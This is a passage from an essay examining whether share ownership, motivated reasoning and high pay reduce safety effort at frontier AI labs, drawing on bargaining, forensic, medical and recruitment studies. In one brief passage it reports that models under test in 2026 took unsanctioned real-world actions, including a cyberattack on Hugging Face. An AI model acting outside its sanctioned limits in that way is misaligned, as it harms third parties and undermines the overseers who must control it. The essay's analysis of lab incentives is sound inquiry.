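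Even if OpenAI had fully kept its promise, a fixed amount of computing for safety would have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is about 2% of the 2025 capacity. The true share could be higher, because the promise covered computing power "secured to date", which may have included chips on order.

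Testing time has come under pressure too. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, whereas one tester of GPT-4 had been given six months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is plausible, and the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing took place. A bigger concern is that some problems emerge only after long use, and automation can't easily shorten the time people need to think of new things to test.

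Evidence on staffing is harder to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team of six or seven people and described the change as routine reorganization. Despite its name, the team mainly explained the company's mission to staff and the public, so the change is weak evidence about research on controlling AI. A few weeks earlier OpenAI had advertised for a head of preparedness, the executive responsible for assessing severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. A company that had lost interest in safety would be unlikely to offer that much, although one executive cannot do the work of a well-equipped team.

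Company documents show the influence of rivals more directly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were in place. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors pressed ahead. Both policies are close to what the race models predict from companies that care about safety but doubt that their rivals will slow down, though a company that simply wanted to avoid falling behind would write similar ones.

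### Whether safety sells

Anthropic is betting that buyers will reward safety, which would ease the conflict between commercial work and safety work. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired in December 2025 that no customer asks for a less safe product, and compared Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's published crash tests.

Commercial incentives can support safety work when the customer benefits from it and can measure the results. A bank that uses an AI model to handle customer records will pay for one that doesn't leak them, and it will soon find out if the model does. Crash tests sell cars because the buyer is one of the people a safer car protects. But a bank that paid extra to reduce the risk of AI escaping human control would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with everybody else in the world, including its competitors. It also couldn't check whether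 the money had reduced the risk.

The market is therefore likely to support research on leaks, errors and misuse that embarrasses customers, and to neglect the risks described as existential in Anthropic's own prospectus. A lab could then employ more safety staff every year while the share working on those risks fell. Neither total safety budgets nor job titles would reveal the change.

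## How a financial stake can change what people believe about risk

Researchers can also do less for safety because they have come to underestimate the danger. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence in the way that suits one's interests, usually without noticing. A greedy researcher believes a model is dangerous and helps to release it anyway for the money, whereas a researcher affected by motivated reasoning would refuse to release a dangerous model but has become convinced that this one is safe enough.

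Lowering a researcher's estimate of the risk can reduce safety work as much as weakening their motivation. A researcher whose estimate of the danger drops from 10% to 5% may put in half the effort while caring as much as ever.

A financial stake could also change how much researchers think the world needs their own lab to stay ahead, not just how dangerous they think AI is. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) quoted Jacob Coxon, who wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect every rival to be less responsible. This is one person's impression, but either belief would be convenient for an employee who owns shares in the lab.

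### What makes a convenient belief possible

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people reach the conclusion they want, such as one that would make them richer, only if they can find reasons that would satisfy a neutral observer. People who reason this way therefore don't feel biased, because they have looked at the evidence and can explain their view.

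A financial stake can change beliefs most easily when the evidence is ambiguous. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI kills everyone, and prominent researchers have given estimates from nearly zero to 99%. If a researcher's estimate drifts from 15% to 5%, a colleague can't identify a mistake.

Slow feedback also makes it easier to keep a mistaken belief about risk. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. But if the true chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade is 10%, someone who puts it at zero has a 90% chance of seeming right when the decade ends. Feedback on smaller failures arrives sooner. In 2026, models being tested at Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, which made it hard to keep believing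 that models always stay inside their tests. Nolan reported that the incidents had alarmed many researchers inside the labs.

Lab researchers also have respectable reasons for continuing their work. Safety research is easier with access to the strongest models, and money from shares can pay for good causes. Someone who has pledged their shares to charity still has a reason to hope the price rises, and can be proud of that reason, so a pledge may reduce bias less than it seems to.

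Researchers can reach biased conclusions even when each step they take is reasonable. Suppose a lab tests 100 models, half of them dangerous, with a test that gives the wrong answer one time in five. After one run, the lab has missed 10 of the 50 dangerous models. If the researchers then rerun every alarming test and accept the new result when it is reassuring, they miss 18, assuming errors on the two runs are independent. The bias comes from rechecking only the alarming results. Rechecking an alarm is still good practice, and here it also cuts the number of safe models wrongly flagged from 10 to 2.

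### Plaintiffs, advisers and expert witnesses

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several co-authors, ran a series of experiments about a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. They gave students the same 27 pages of evidence, randomly assigned each one the role of plaintiff or defendant, and asked them to guess how much a real judge had awarded. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants' on average. The students had no reason to bluff, because they guessed before bargaining and, in the 1997 experiment, earned money or course credit for accuracy.

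Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the gap to people evaluating the evidence selectively. If they are right, people should be less biased when they read the evidence before learning which side they are on. In a 1995 version of the experiment, 28% of pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who learned them after reading. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated that experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely the same results.

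The effect also appears when the stake is a payment for giving advice. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a client, and offered them a commission for recommending a particular one. Advisers who learned about the commission before assessing the investments recommended the commissioned one more often than those who learned about it afterwards.

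Every adviser knew about the commission before giving advice, so greed alone can't explain the difference. Advisers who had already formed an opinion would have had to contradict it to earn the money, while those who knew about the money first could form a convenient opinion from the start. AI researchers are nearly always in the same position as the second group, because they know about their shares before they look at any new evidence.

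Professionals show the same bias. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. In real trials, lawyers can choose experts who already agree with them, but here the researchers assigned the sides. The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution still tended to give higher risk scores.

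*Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) reports a gap of up to 0.85 standard deviations between the scores given by prosecution and defence experts. At that size, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. Not every expert was biased, and Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that most people in the field try to be objective. The experts were using standard scoring instruments designed to limit personal judgement, whereas estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe involves much more judgement and has no agreed instrument.

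Telling people about the bias doesn't seem to help. Babcock and colleagues found that students who had been warned expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Making students list the weaknesses in their own case did help. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 with this exercise and $21,783 without it, and 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35%. The study had only 49 pairs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

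This suggests that a lab would achieve little with a training course on conflicts of interest, but might achieve more by making staff write down the best case against a release. But the students had held their roles for less than an hour. Writing down the opposing case may not be enough for a researcher who has owned shares for years and spent much of that time explaining to friends and job candidates why the lab does good. Similarly, according to *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, an auditor who has argued that a client will succeed is likely to recall those arguments more easily when later writing a formal report on whether the client can survive.

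### Bankers who bought at the top

It is hard to tell from what people say whether a convenient belief is sincere, so Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked at what bankers did with their own money. Before the financial crisis, American banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Many people later suspected that the bankers had known house prices would crash. If the bankers had known, they should have sold their own homes before the crash, or at least stopped buying.

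Cheng and colleagues sampled 400 mid-level managers in this business, mostly from the registration list for a 2006 industry conference. They traced the managers' home purchases and sales through public records, and did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in property. The table shows the sum of their yearly rates for 2004 to 2006, when prices were near their peak.

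| Per 100 homeowners, 2004–2006 | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Second homes or more expensive homes bought | 29 | 22 | 20 |

The managers sold less and bought more. In most single years the differences are small enough to be chance, but the 2005 gap in purchases between managers and analysts is too large for that. That gap was also larger in Southern California, where the bubble was worse, than in New York. Over the decade, the managers' housing investments did significantly worse than those of either comparison group. Bonuses can't easily explain the pattern, because the analysts worked for similar firms and their incomes also rose.

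This is good evidence that most of these managers were sincere, but much weaker evidence about why they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues note that badly designed incentives can distort beliefs and that their results fit this explanation, but that their tests cannot separate it from others. People who were optimistic about housing may have chosen to work in mortgages, and a careful person might have missed the bubble too. Cheng and colleagues also could not see whether managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as betting against housing stocks, though such bets were difficult and expensive.

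Managers at firms whose share prices fell furthest in the crisis did especially badly with their own homes. We would expect this if people at the most exposed firms were also the most convinced that housing was safe, whether because of their financial stake or their colleagues' influence.

A similar test would not work well for AI researchers who fear human extinction, because selling shares would not protect them from it. A researcher who keeps shares may be just as worried as one who sells. The test could work for lesser dangers, such as an accident that would ruin the company without killing its employees. If many researchers with access to unreleased models sold as soon as the lock-up allowed, outsiders would have some reason to worry, although people also sell to buy a house or to avoid having all their money in one company.

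### Drug trials and gifts to doctors

Andreas Lundh and co-authors combined the evidence on industry funding of medical research in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses such research. Manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

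Sponsored studies did not score worse on the usual measures of quality, and their researchers did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Even when researchers are unbiased, companies can influence results by comparing a new drug with a weak alternative or by leaving disappointing trials unpublished, and they may also choose to test the drugs most likely to work. Conclusions matched the study's own results less often when a manufacturer had paid for the study. This is better evidence of motivated reasoning, because authors interpret their results in the conclusion.

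AI labs have at least as much freedom. They choose many of the tests for dangerous capabilities, decide how hard to try to make the model fail, and report what the results mean. An honest researcher who does all of this well can still favour the employer slightly at each stage.

Jason Dana and George Loewenstein applied research on self-serving bias to doctors in *A Social Science Perspective on Gifts to Physicians From Industry* (2003). They argued that common policies treat a gift as a bribe that a doctor can choose to resist. If the influence is mostly unconscious, an honest doctor can't resist it by trying harder, and even a small gift may matter. This account fits a 2001 survey of trainee doctors, in which 61% said that drug companies' promotions did not affect their own prescribing, but only 16% thought the same of other doctors.

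Disclosure is the usual remedy, but it doesn't remove the interest that causes the bias, and it can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Advisers who earned more for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more for high estimates suggested about $20, and about $24 when they had to disclose that incentive. Disclosure may have made them feel free to exaggerate, or they may have expected listeners to discount what they said. Listeners did discount the advice, but not enough to make up for the higher suggestions.

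It is therefore useful to know that a researcher who calls a model safe owns $40 million of shares in its maker, but the public can't work out from this how much to adjust for the stake. The researcher may not know either. Some proposals would instead remove the stake, for example by paying evaluators in cash.

### What researchers believe, by employer

If owning shares makes AI look safer, people at AI companies should worry less about it than people at universities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) offer one of the few comparisons. In June and July 2024 they surveyed people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations, and the rest in industry or government.

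Researchers at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But when O'Donovan and colleagues asked everyone to name their biggest worry, firm researchers named hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%) more often than others did, and environmental harm less often (about 0% against 2%). One wouldn't expect complaints about hype from people whose shares had led them to overrate their products. Firm researchers may mention hype more because they see the products fail more often.

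Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about 3% of its sample named existential risk as their main worry, and that the share was similar in industry and academia. This is weak evidence that money makes no difference. Industry and government together probably supplied only about 850 of the written answers, so the survey could easily have missed a difference of one percentage point between employers. Someone can also think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud, because fraud is already happening. Fewer than 8% of the people invited responded.

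The survey also took place before the largest fortunes were made and before the incidents of 2026. O'Donovan and colleagues did not report results for individual companies, and most industry researchers have never worked at a frontier lab. No published survey appears to compare the risk estimates of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind with those of similar researchers elsewhere.

Even a large gap in risk estimates between people at different employers would be hard to interpret. People who think AI is safe may be more willing to work for an AI company, in which case the difference existed before they received any shares. Lab staff also know things that outsiders don't. They may have seen a safety method work well, or seen an unreleased model do something frightening, and either could change a reasonable person's estimate. Outsiders have interests too. A charity that works on AI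 risk raises money more easily when donors are frightened, and an academic who has called the fears absurd would be embarrassed to change position.

A better test would follow the same people as their wealth changed. The jump in Anthropic's share price soon after the listing gave researchers an unusual chance to do this. If staff had recorded their risk estimates before and after the jump, a general fall in those estimates would have been suggestive but not conclusive, because news of a more capable model could both raise the share price and change views of the danger. Comparing staff who had large holdings with those who had small ones would help, since they would all have seen the same news.

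### Rich people with high estimates

Many people with much to gain from AI say openly that it could be catastrophic. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is not unusual. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. For comparison, in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

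Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in a personal statement quoted by Nolan that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior employees tend to own the most shares. If the main effect of owning shares were to make the danger seem smaller, Marks should have seen less concern among senior employees.

This counts against the simplest version of the theory, but not conclusively. Anthropic attracted people who were already worried, especially in its early years, so its senior staff might be even more worried if they had no shares, and nobody can observe whether they would be. Marks was also giving an impression, and people who speak in public may not be typical.

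Cynics argue instead that frightening statements are good for business. Axios reports that some people took Hubinger's post, published weeks before a listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, for "fear marketing", while others saw it as a terrible communications mistake. But admitting that a company has no plan for controlling its future products seems unlikely to reassure investors, and Hinton, who no longer works for an AI company, has given a similar estimate of 10–20%.

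A high risk estimate may also mean less to the person who gives it than to the person who hears it. According to Axios, a 10% estimate inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. If a researcher says 10% but works as though the chance were 1%, the stated belief no longer affects their safety motivation. Repeating the number at work every day might make it easier to say it without acting on it.

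A high estimate of the danger doesn't determine what a lab should do about it. Researchers who believe that AI may kill everyone can also believe that their own company reduces the chance of that happening. The second belief lets them act on their fear by doing the work they are paid to do.

### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

Marks said that companies keep building AI partly out of commercial pressure and partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Anthropic similarly argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have careful developers in the lead than to leave that position to others.

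Whether this is true depends on a few quantities. Suppose that a rival will build the technology first if the careful lab drops out, with a chance r of catastrophe. If the careful lab takes part, it has a chance w of getting there first, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is only s. But its participation also makes everyone hurry, which adds x to the danger whoever wins. The total danger if it takes part is

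ws + (1 − w)r + x

This is less than r only when

x < w(r − s)

With w = 40%, r = 20% and s = 10%, taking part makes the world safer if the extra hurry adds less than 4 percentage points to the risk.

A researcher who wants to conclude that their lab should stay in the race can get there through small errors. If they put their lab's chance of winning at 50% instead of 40%, the danger from a rival at 24% instead of 20%, and the danger from their own lab at 8% instead of 10%, the limit on how much risk the extra hurry can add doubles from 4 percentage points to 8. If the hurry actually adds 6 points, the lab should leave the race, but the researcher's estimates favor staying. Nobody can measure those three probabilities or the risk added by hurrying well enough to prove the researcher wrong.

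The evidence on each of these assumptions is mixed. The argument needs the careful lab to stay careful under pressure, but Anthropic dropped its pledge on safeguards in February 2026, citing competitors, which suggests that a careful lab may become more like its rivals as the race gets harder. In the simple race model described earlier, adding a third firm raised the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points. However, that model assumed identical firms, and economists disagree about whether more competitors make such races more dangerous.

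The formula also leaves out benefits that could strengthen the argument. A frontier lab can publish safety methods that its rivals adopt, which lowers r. Governments may also take its warnings more seriously because it understands the technology and has something to lose. Someone who thinks these effects are large could reasonably support the lab even if it had little chance of winning.

If a lab can easily replace a researcher who trains models, that person's resignation will barely slow the lab down, but by the same reasoning their staying does little good. An unusually good safety researcher may be harder to replace and so has a better case for staying. People sometimes use whichever argument is convenient, treating themselves as replaceable when they consider the harm they do and as irreplaceable when they consider the good.

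Staff at every lab can make the same argument about all the others. If researchers at four labs each believe that theirs is the most responsible, at least three of the groups are mistaken. Money is one possible reason, but people also tend to trust colleagues they know and distrust strangers, so someone whose friends all work at one lab might think well of it without owning shares. This social pressure could easily be stronger than financial pressure, and the two are hard to separate because lab staff experience both.

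The argument is convenient for shareholders because, under it, they have a duty to do what raises the value of their shares. It may still be true, just as vaccines work even though scientists at vaccine companies profit from the belief that they do. It makes sense to give less weight to shareholders' belief in the argument and to examine its premises separately, preferably with help from people who would gain nothing either way.

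Shareholders can make their beliefs about risk easier to trust by saying in advance what would change them. Someone who thinks their lab must race because a rival is reckless should be able to say how careful the rival would have to become, or how far their own lab's standards would have to slip, before they would want the lab to stop. They should also welcome rules that slow every lab equally. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said he favours such binding rules as well as voluntary steps by the labs. A researcher risks little by supporting these rules while they are unlikely to pass, so the support would be more convincing from someone who had also named conditions under which their own lab should slow down alone.

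## Who joins and who stays when pay is very high

A lab's staff can become less concerned about safety on average even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a lab has 100 employees, and 80 of them work there mainly because of its mission. It then hires 400 more, of whom 160 (40%) are mission-driven. The lab now has 240 mission-driven people among 500, so their share has fallen from 80% to 48%.

The lab also has three times as many mission-driven people as before, so it may well do more safety work. The falling share matters more for group decisions. If five randomly chosen employees meet to discuss whether to delay a launch, the chance that most of them are mission-driven drops from about 94% to 46%.

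Departures also change the mix of staff. If 15% of the mission-driven staff and 5% of the others leave each year and the lab hires nobody new, the mission-driven share falls from 48% to 42% in two years. This could happen if people resign over safety. But people who came for the money may retire once they have it. If that reverses the two rates, the mission-driven share rises to 54%.

High pay lowers the share of mission-driven recruits only if it attracts other people more strongly. Economists have tested this by randomly varying what job advertisements offer, and have found conflicting results.

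### Recruiting in Uganda, Mexico and Zambia

For *Essays in Development Economics*, Deserranno (2015) worked with BRAC, a large charity recruiting women in rural Uganda as health promoters, who would visit households, give health advice and check on pregnant women. The promoters received no salary but earned a margin on goods they sold, such as soap and salt. Their earnings varied so much that Deserranno could truthfully advertise the same job in three ways. In some villages, leaflets said that promoters earned up to 200,000 shillings a month, slightly more than local women typically earned from their main work. In other villages, the leaflets gave either the average, 30,000, or the minimum, 7,000.

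J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that the highest advertised earnings figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy and the lowest about two. But women who had already volunteered in health were 36% less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure than when they saw the lowest, while women who had not volunteered in health were three times as likely to apply. Deserranno later invited the women BRAC had hired to donate privately to a health charity, and those recruited with the highest figure gave 55% less than those recruited with the lowest.

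They were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Some were probably disappointed to earn less than they had expected. However, the gap shrinks by 40% after adjusting for how prosocial the women were (how much they cared about helping others), so the advertisement seems to have affected retention partly by changing who joined. The more prosocial women also visited more households and carried out more checks before and after births. J-PAL reports that BRAC has since put more emphasis on volunteering when it recruits.

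In Mexico, higher pay did not have this drawback. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a government drive to recruit 350 development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. The government randomly assigned recruitment sites to offer either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month. The higher wage attracted 26% more applicants. Applicants at the higher-wage sites were more intelligent on average, had earned more in other jobs and scored higher on motivation for public service. But the motivation questions were part of the screening exam for the job, and applicants had more reason to overstate their motivation when the job paid more.

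*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) also measured how well recruits did the job. Zambia's government was hiring community health workers in 48 districts. In half of them, recruitment posters used the phrase "boost your career" and described a path to becoming a nurse or clinical officer. In the other half, the posters emphasized serving the community. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects. Any later difference in performance should therefore come from who had joined, not from what the job offered them.

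The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. They seemed slightly less prosocial on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and it didn't appear among the applicants with the best exam results, from whom the selection panels mostly chose. Recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower. However, the posters didn't mention pay, so the experiment is more about the effect of ambition than of money.

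### Why the results differ

Deserranno (*Financial Incentives as Signals*, 2019) argues that the Ugandan women used the advertised pay to guess what the job was like. In a separate experiment, about 47% of women who saw the highest figure thought health promoters worked mainly for the money, compared with 40% of those who saw the lowest. BRAC was new to these villages, and the job combined health visits with selling. In Mexico and Zambia, the employer was the government, which applicants already knew, and the jobs had no commercial side, so applicants had less to guess about.

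Another explanation concerns what else applicants could do. In a simplified version of Dal Bó and colleagues' model, a person wants a public service job if

y + m > v

where y is the pay, m is what serving the public is worth to them, and v is the value of their best alternative. Abler people have a higher v. Suppose the pay is 10. Someone with an alternative worth 15 applies only if m is above 5. If the pay rises to just over 15, they will apply even if they don't care about the public at all. When ability and public spirit are unrelated, then, higher pay attracts abler people who care less on average.

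But suppose that people with more ability also care more, so that v is always twice m. The condition becomes m < y. When pay is 10, the job attracts only people with m below 10. Raising pay to 15 adds people with m between 10 and 15, who are more able and more public-spirited than anyone who applied at 10. The results from Mexico fit this case.

Ashraf and colleagues show that an employer can avoid the trade-off between ability and public spirit even if the two are unrelated in the population. Very able people have good alternatives, so they will apply for a modestly paid health job only if they care a lot about helping. An employer who picks the most able applicants will therefore get people who care a lot, while one who picks at random may get people who care less.

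That reasoning is less reassuring for a frontier lab because it works only if the most able candidates could earn more elsewhere. A lab that matches its rivals' offers can attract those candidates even if m is close to zero. The gap between a lab's pay and its rivals' pay should therefore matter more for selection than the amount the lab pays. A lab that offers $1 million to people who could get $1.5 million from a rival selects more strongly for commitment than a charity that pays $100,000 to people who could earn the same elsewhere.

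Like the BRAC job, a job at a frontier lab mixes a social purpose with a commercial one, so candidates may take very high pay as a sign that the commercial side comes first. The effect is probably weaker than in Uganda because the labs are famous and candidates can learn about them from other sources.

### Scientists who accept less

Scientists are more like AI researchers than health workers are, and there is some evidence that they will give up pay to do the science they want. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern compared several job offers that the same biologists had received, and found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid less. Comparing different scientists would hide this trade-off, because the most able tend to get both more money and more freedom. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, put the pay cut at roughly 20% for industry jobs that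 let researchers publish.

Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, question whether scientists in general will accept lower salaries to be able to publish. They asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to take otherwise similar jobs with different opportunities to publish. The answers varied widely. Many respondents cared little about publishing, and some seemed to regard it as a burden. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), they surveyed more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering and again found that only some were unwilling to give up publishing.

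When pay differs this much, people sort themselves into jobs that suit them. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who wanted to work in industry already cared more about salary and had a weaker "taste for science" than those who wanted academic careers. Much of the difference between the two groups was there before anyone was hired, so someone who compared them ten years later might wrongly conclude that corporate pay had corrupted the industry group.

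A company that wants secrecy can therefore get it cheaply by hiring scientists who don't mind giving up publishing. But more capable scientists ask for more money to give it up, so the company may end up with weaker staff.

AI researchers probably differ at least as much over safety. A lab with a reckless reputation could fill many of its jobs at ordinary pay with people who aren't worried. If it then raised pay to recruit more widely, the extra recruits would be people who had been too uneasy to join for less. High pay could therefore increase the average level of concern at such a lab, although the new recruits would have agreed to set their doubts aside for money.

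Accepting lower pay can also be an investment. Sauermann and Roach point out that some scientists want to publish because it will help them earn more later. Similarly, someone who took a lower salary at Anthropic in 2022 may have wanted to make AI safe or expected the shares to do well. Many people probably had both reasons.

### How the labs' staff have changed

According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good. The company now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

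Dario Amodei seems to share some of the worry. A source told Mills that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. This is a second-hand account of a private doubt, and former employees of any fast-growing company may remember its early days too fondly. But Samuel Marks's impression that senior staff at Anthropic are more concerned about AI is also consistent with this worry, since people who joined earlier are more likely to be senior.

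Part of the change comes from the kinds of jobs Anthropic needs to fill. Fore reported that the company had more than 500 openings in August 2026, including about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. If salespeople care less about AI risk than researchers do, hiring many of them lowers the average level of concern at the company without changing researchers' concern. That would matter if the sales staff influence what the company builds, but it would not mean that high pay had attracted a different kind of researcher.

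Anthropic also risks losing applicants it used to attract easily. Some prominent people in AI safety broke with the company before its listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers Adler knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". If people with that view stop applying, the share of applicants worried about safety will fall whatever the company pays.

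*Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) quotes a blog post in which Amodei wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei claims that a rival tends to adopt the practice after hearing this several times. If so, researchers who care about safety can influence companies they never work for. But new employees have an obvious reason to flatter the chief executive when explaining why they joined, and Amodei has an interest in believing them.

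At OpenAI, selection has probably worked in the opposite direction. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. When worried people move between labs, the industry's total concern stays the same, but the lab they leave has fewer people to object. If Jacob Coxon was right that OpenAI's staff had absorbed the stakes less deeply than Anthropic's, the difference could come from who joined each company, what they heard once there, or both.

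Much less is public about how Google DeepMind judges candidates' motives. Its parent company, Alphabet, is so large that its shares are unlikely to multiply in value as an AI start-up's can. All else being equal, people who mainly want to get rich quickly should therefore prefer a start-up.

High pay also draws researchers out of universities. Sanders and Schneier cite an estimate that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry within a year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The ratio compares two extreme groups, so it exaggerates how much the typical researcher who moves differs from one who stays. Still, if the strongest young academics keep joining companies, fewer outsiders will be able to check the companies' safety claims.

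### Asking candidates about the stock going to zero

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant told Mills they were asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons, sending its stock to zero. Interviewers work from suggested questions, not a fixed script, so other applicants remember a more general question about giving up revenue for safety. Interviewers also ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced.

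Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, says the company has held culture interviews since it was founded. Two former employees told Mills that the question about the stock is newer, and posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025. The company would have had less need to ask it when most of the staff came from the safety community.

The question is a weak test of motives because candidates can easily guess the right answer and give it whether or not they mean it. Fore reported that some candidates pay more than $4,000 for private coaching before their interviews, and the founder of one coaching company said the expense made sense when it could raise a salary by $200,000. Coaching may mostly help with technical interviews, but anyone willing to spend that much will presumably also prepare for a question that is widely discussed online.

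Suppose that 40% of applicants are mainly mission-driven. The table shows how the interview would change that share among those who pass.

| Mission-driven applicants who pass | Other applicants who pass | Mission-driven share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 67% |
| 90% | 70% | 46% |
| 80% | 90% | 37% |

In the first case the interview works well. In the second, most of the others have learned what to say, and the interview achieves little. The third is worse than having no interview, and it could happen if interviewers mark candidates down for being candid. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like the answer. Someone who cares about safety could easily say the same thing, because a person can support a decision that makes their stock worthless without being happy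 about it.

The question about a past moral quandary is probably more useful, because a convincing story is harder to invent than an opinion, and an interviewer can ask for details or check with a former colleague. An applicant's account of delaying a product over a safety problem, and losing a promotion for it, is better evidence than any answer about a hypothetical crash.

The interview question may also work as an advertisement. In Uganda and Zambia, the wording of a leaflet or poster changed who applied. Hearing that Anthropic might one day give up its business for safety may lead some candidates to work elsewhere and make those who are worried about AI keener to join. This works only if candidates believe that the company means it, and the effect on applications will be small if they hear the question only after applying. But press coverage has now made the question known to future applicants.

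### Taking less money

Accepting lower pay would be stronger evidence of commitment because the candidate gives up money. Suppose a rival offers everyone $1 million a year, and working at a safety-focused lab is worth an extra $300,000 a year to committed candidates but only $50,000 to those who merely like its reputation. If the lab offers $800,000, committed candidates will join because the job is worth $1.1 million to them. The others value it at $850,000 and will go to the rival. Any salary between $700,000 and $950,000 would separate the two groups without an interview.

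Anthropic's policy of not negotiating pay has a little of this effect. Candidates with a better offer elsewhere can't use it to get more money, so they give something up by joining. But when part of the pay comes in shares, a candidate who expects Anthropic's shares to triple may think its offer is the best available, even if a rival promises a higher salary. The fortunes earlier employees made will encourage that belief.

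The main objection to paying less is that many able people care about both safety and money. In the example, a researcher who values the lab's mission at $150,000 a year would turn down the $800,000 offer and join the rival. This researcher is less committed than the lab's ideal recruit but much more committed than the people it wanted to deter. Paying only $100,000 less than the rival would attract this researcher and still deter the others. But no lab knows how much each candidate values its mission, so any discount large enough to deter most people unconcerned about safety will also lose some people worth hiring.

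Losing brilliant researchers with mixed motives could make AI less safe. One of them may find a flaw that several devoted but less able colleagues would miss, much as Zambia's more ambitious recruits did more for children's health. A researcher who left would also take their skills to a competitor, although a competitor with few staff who worry about safety might benefit from having one more.

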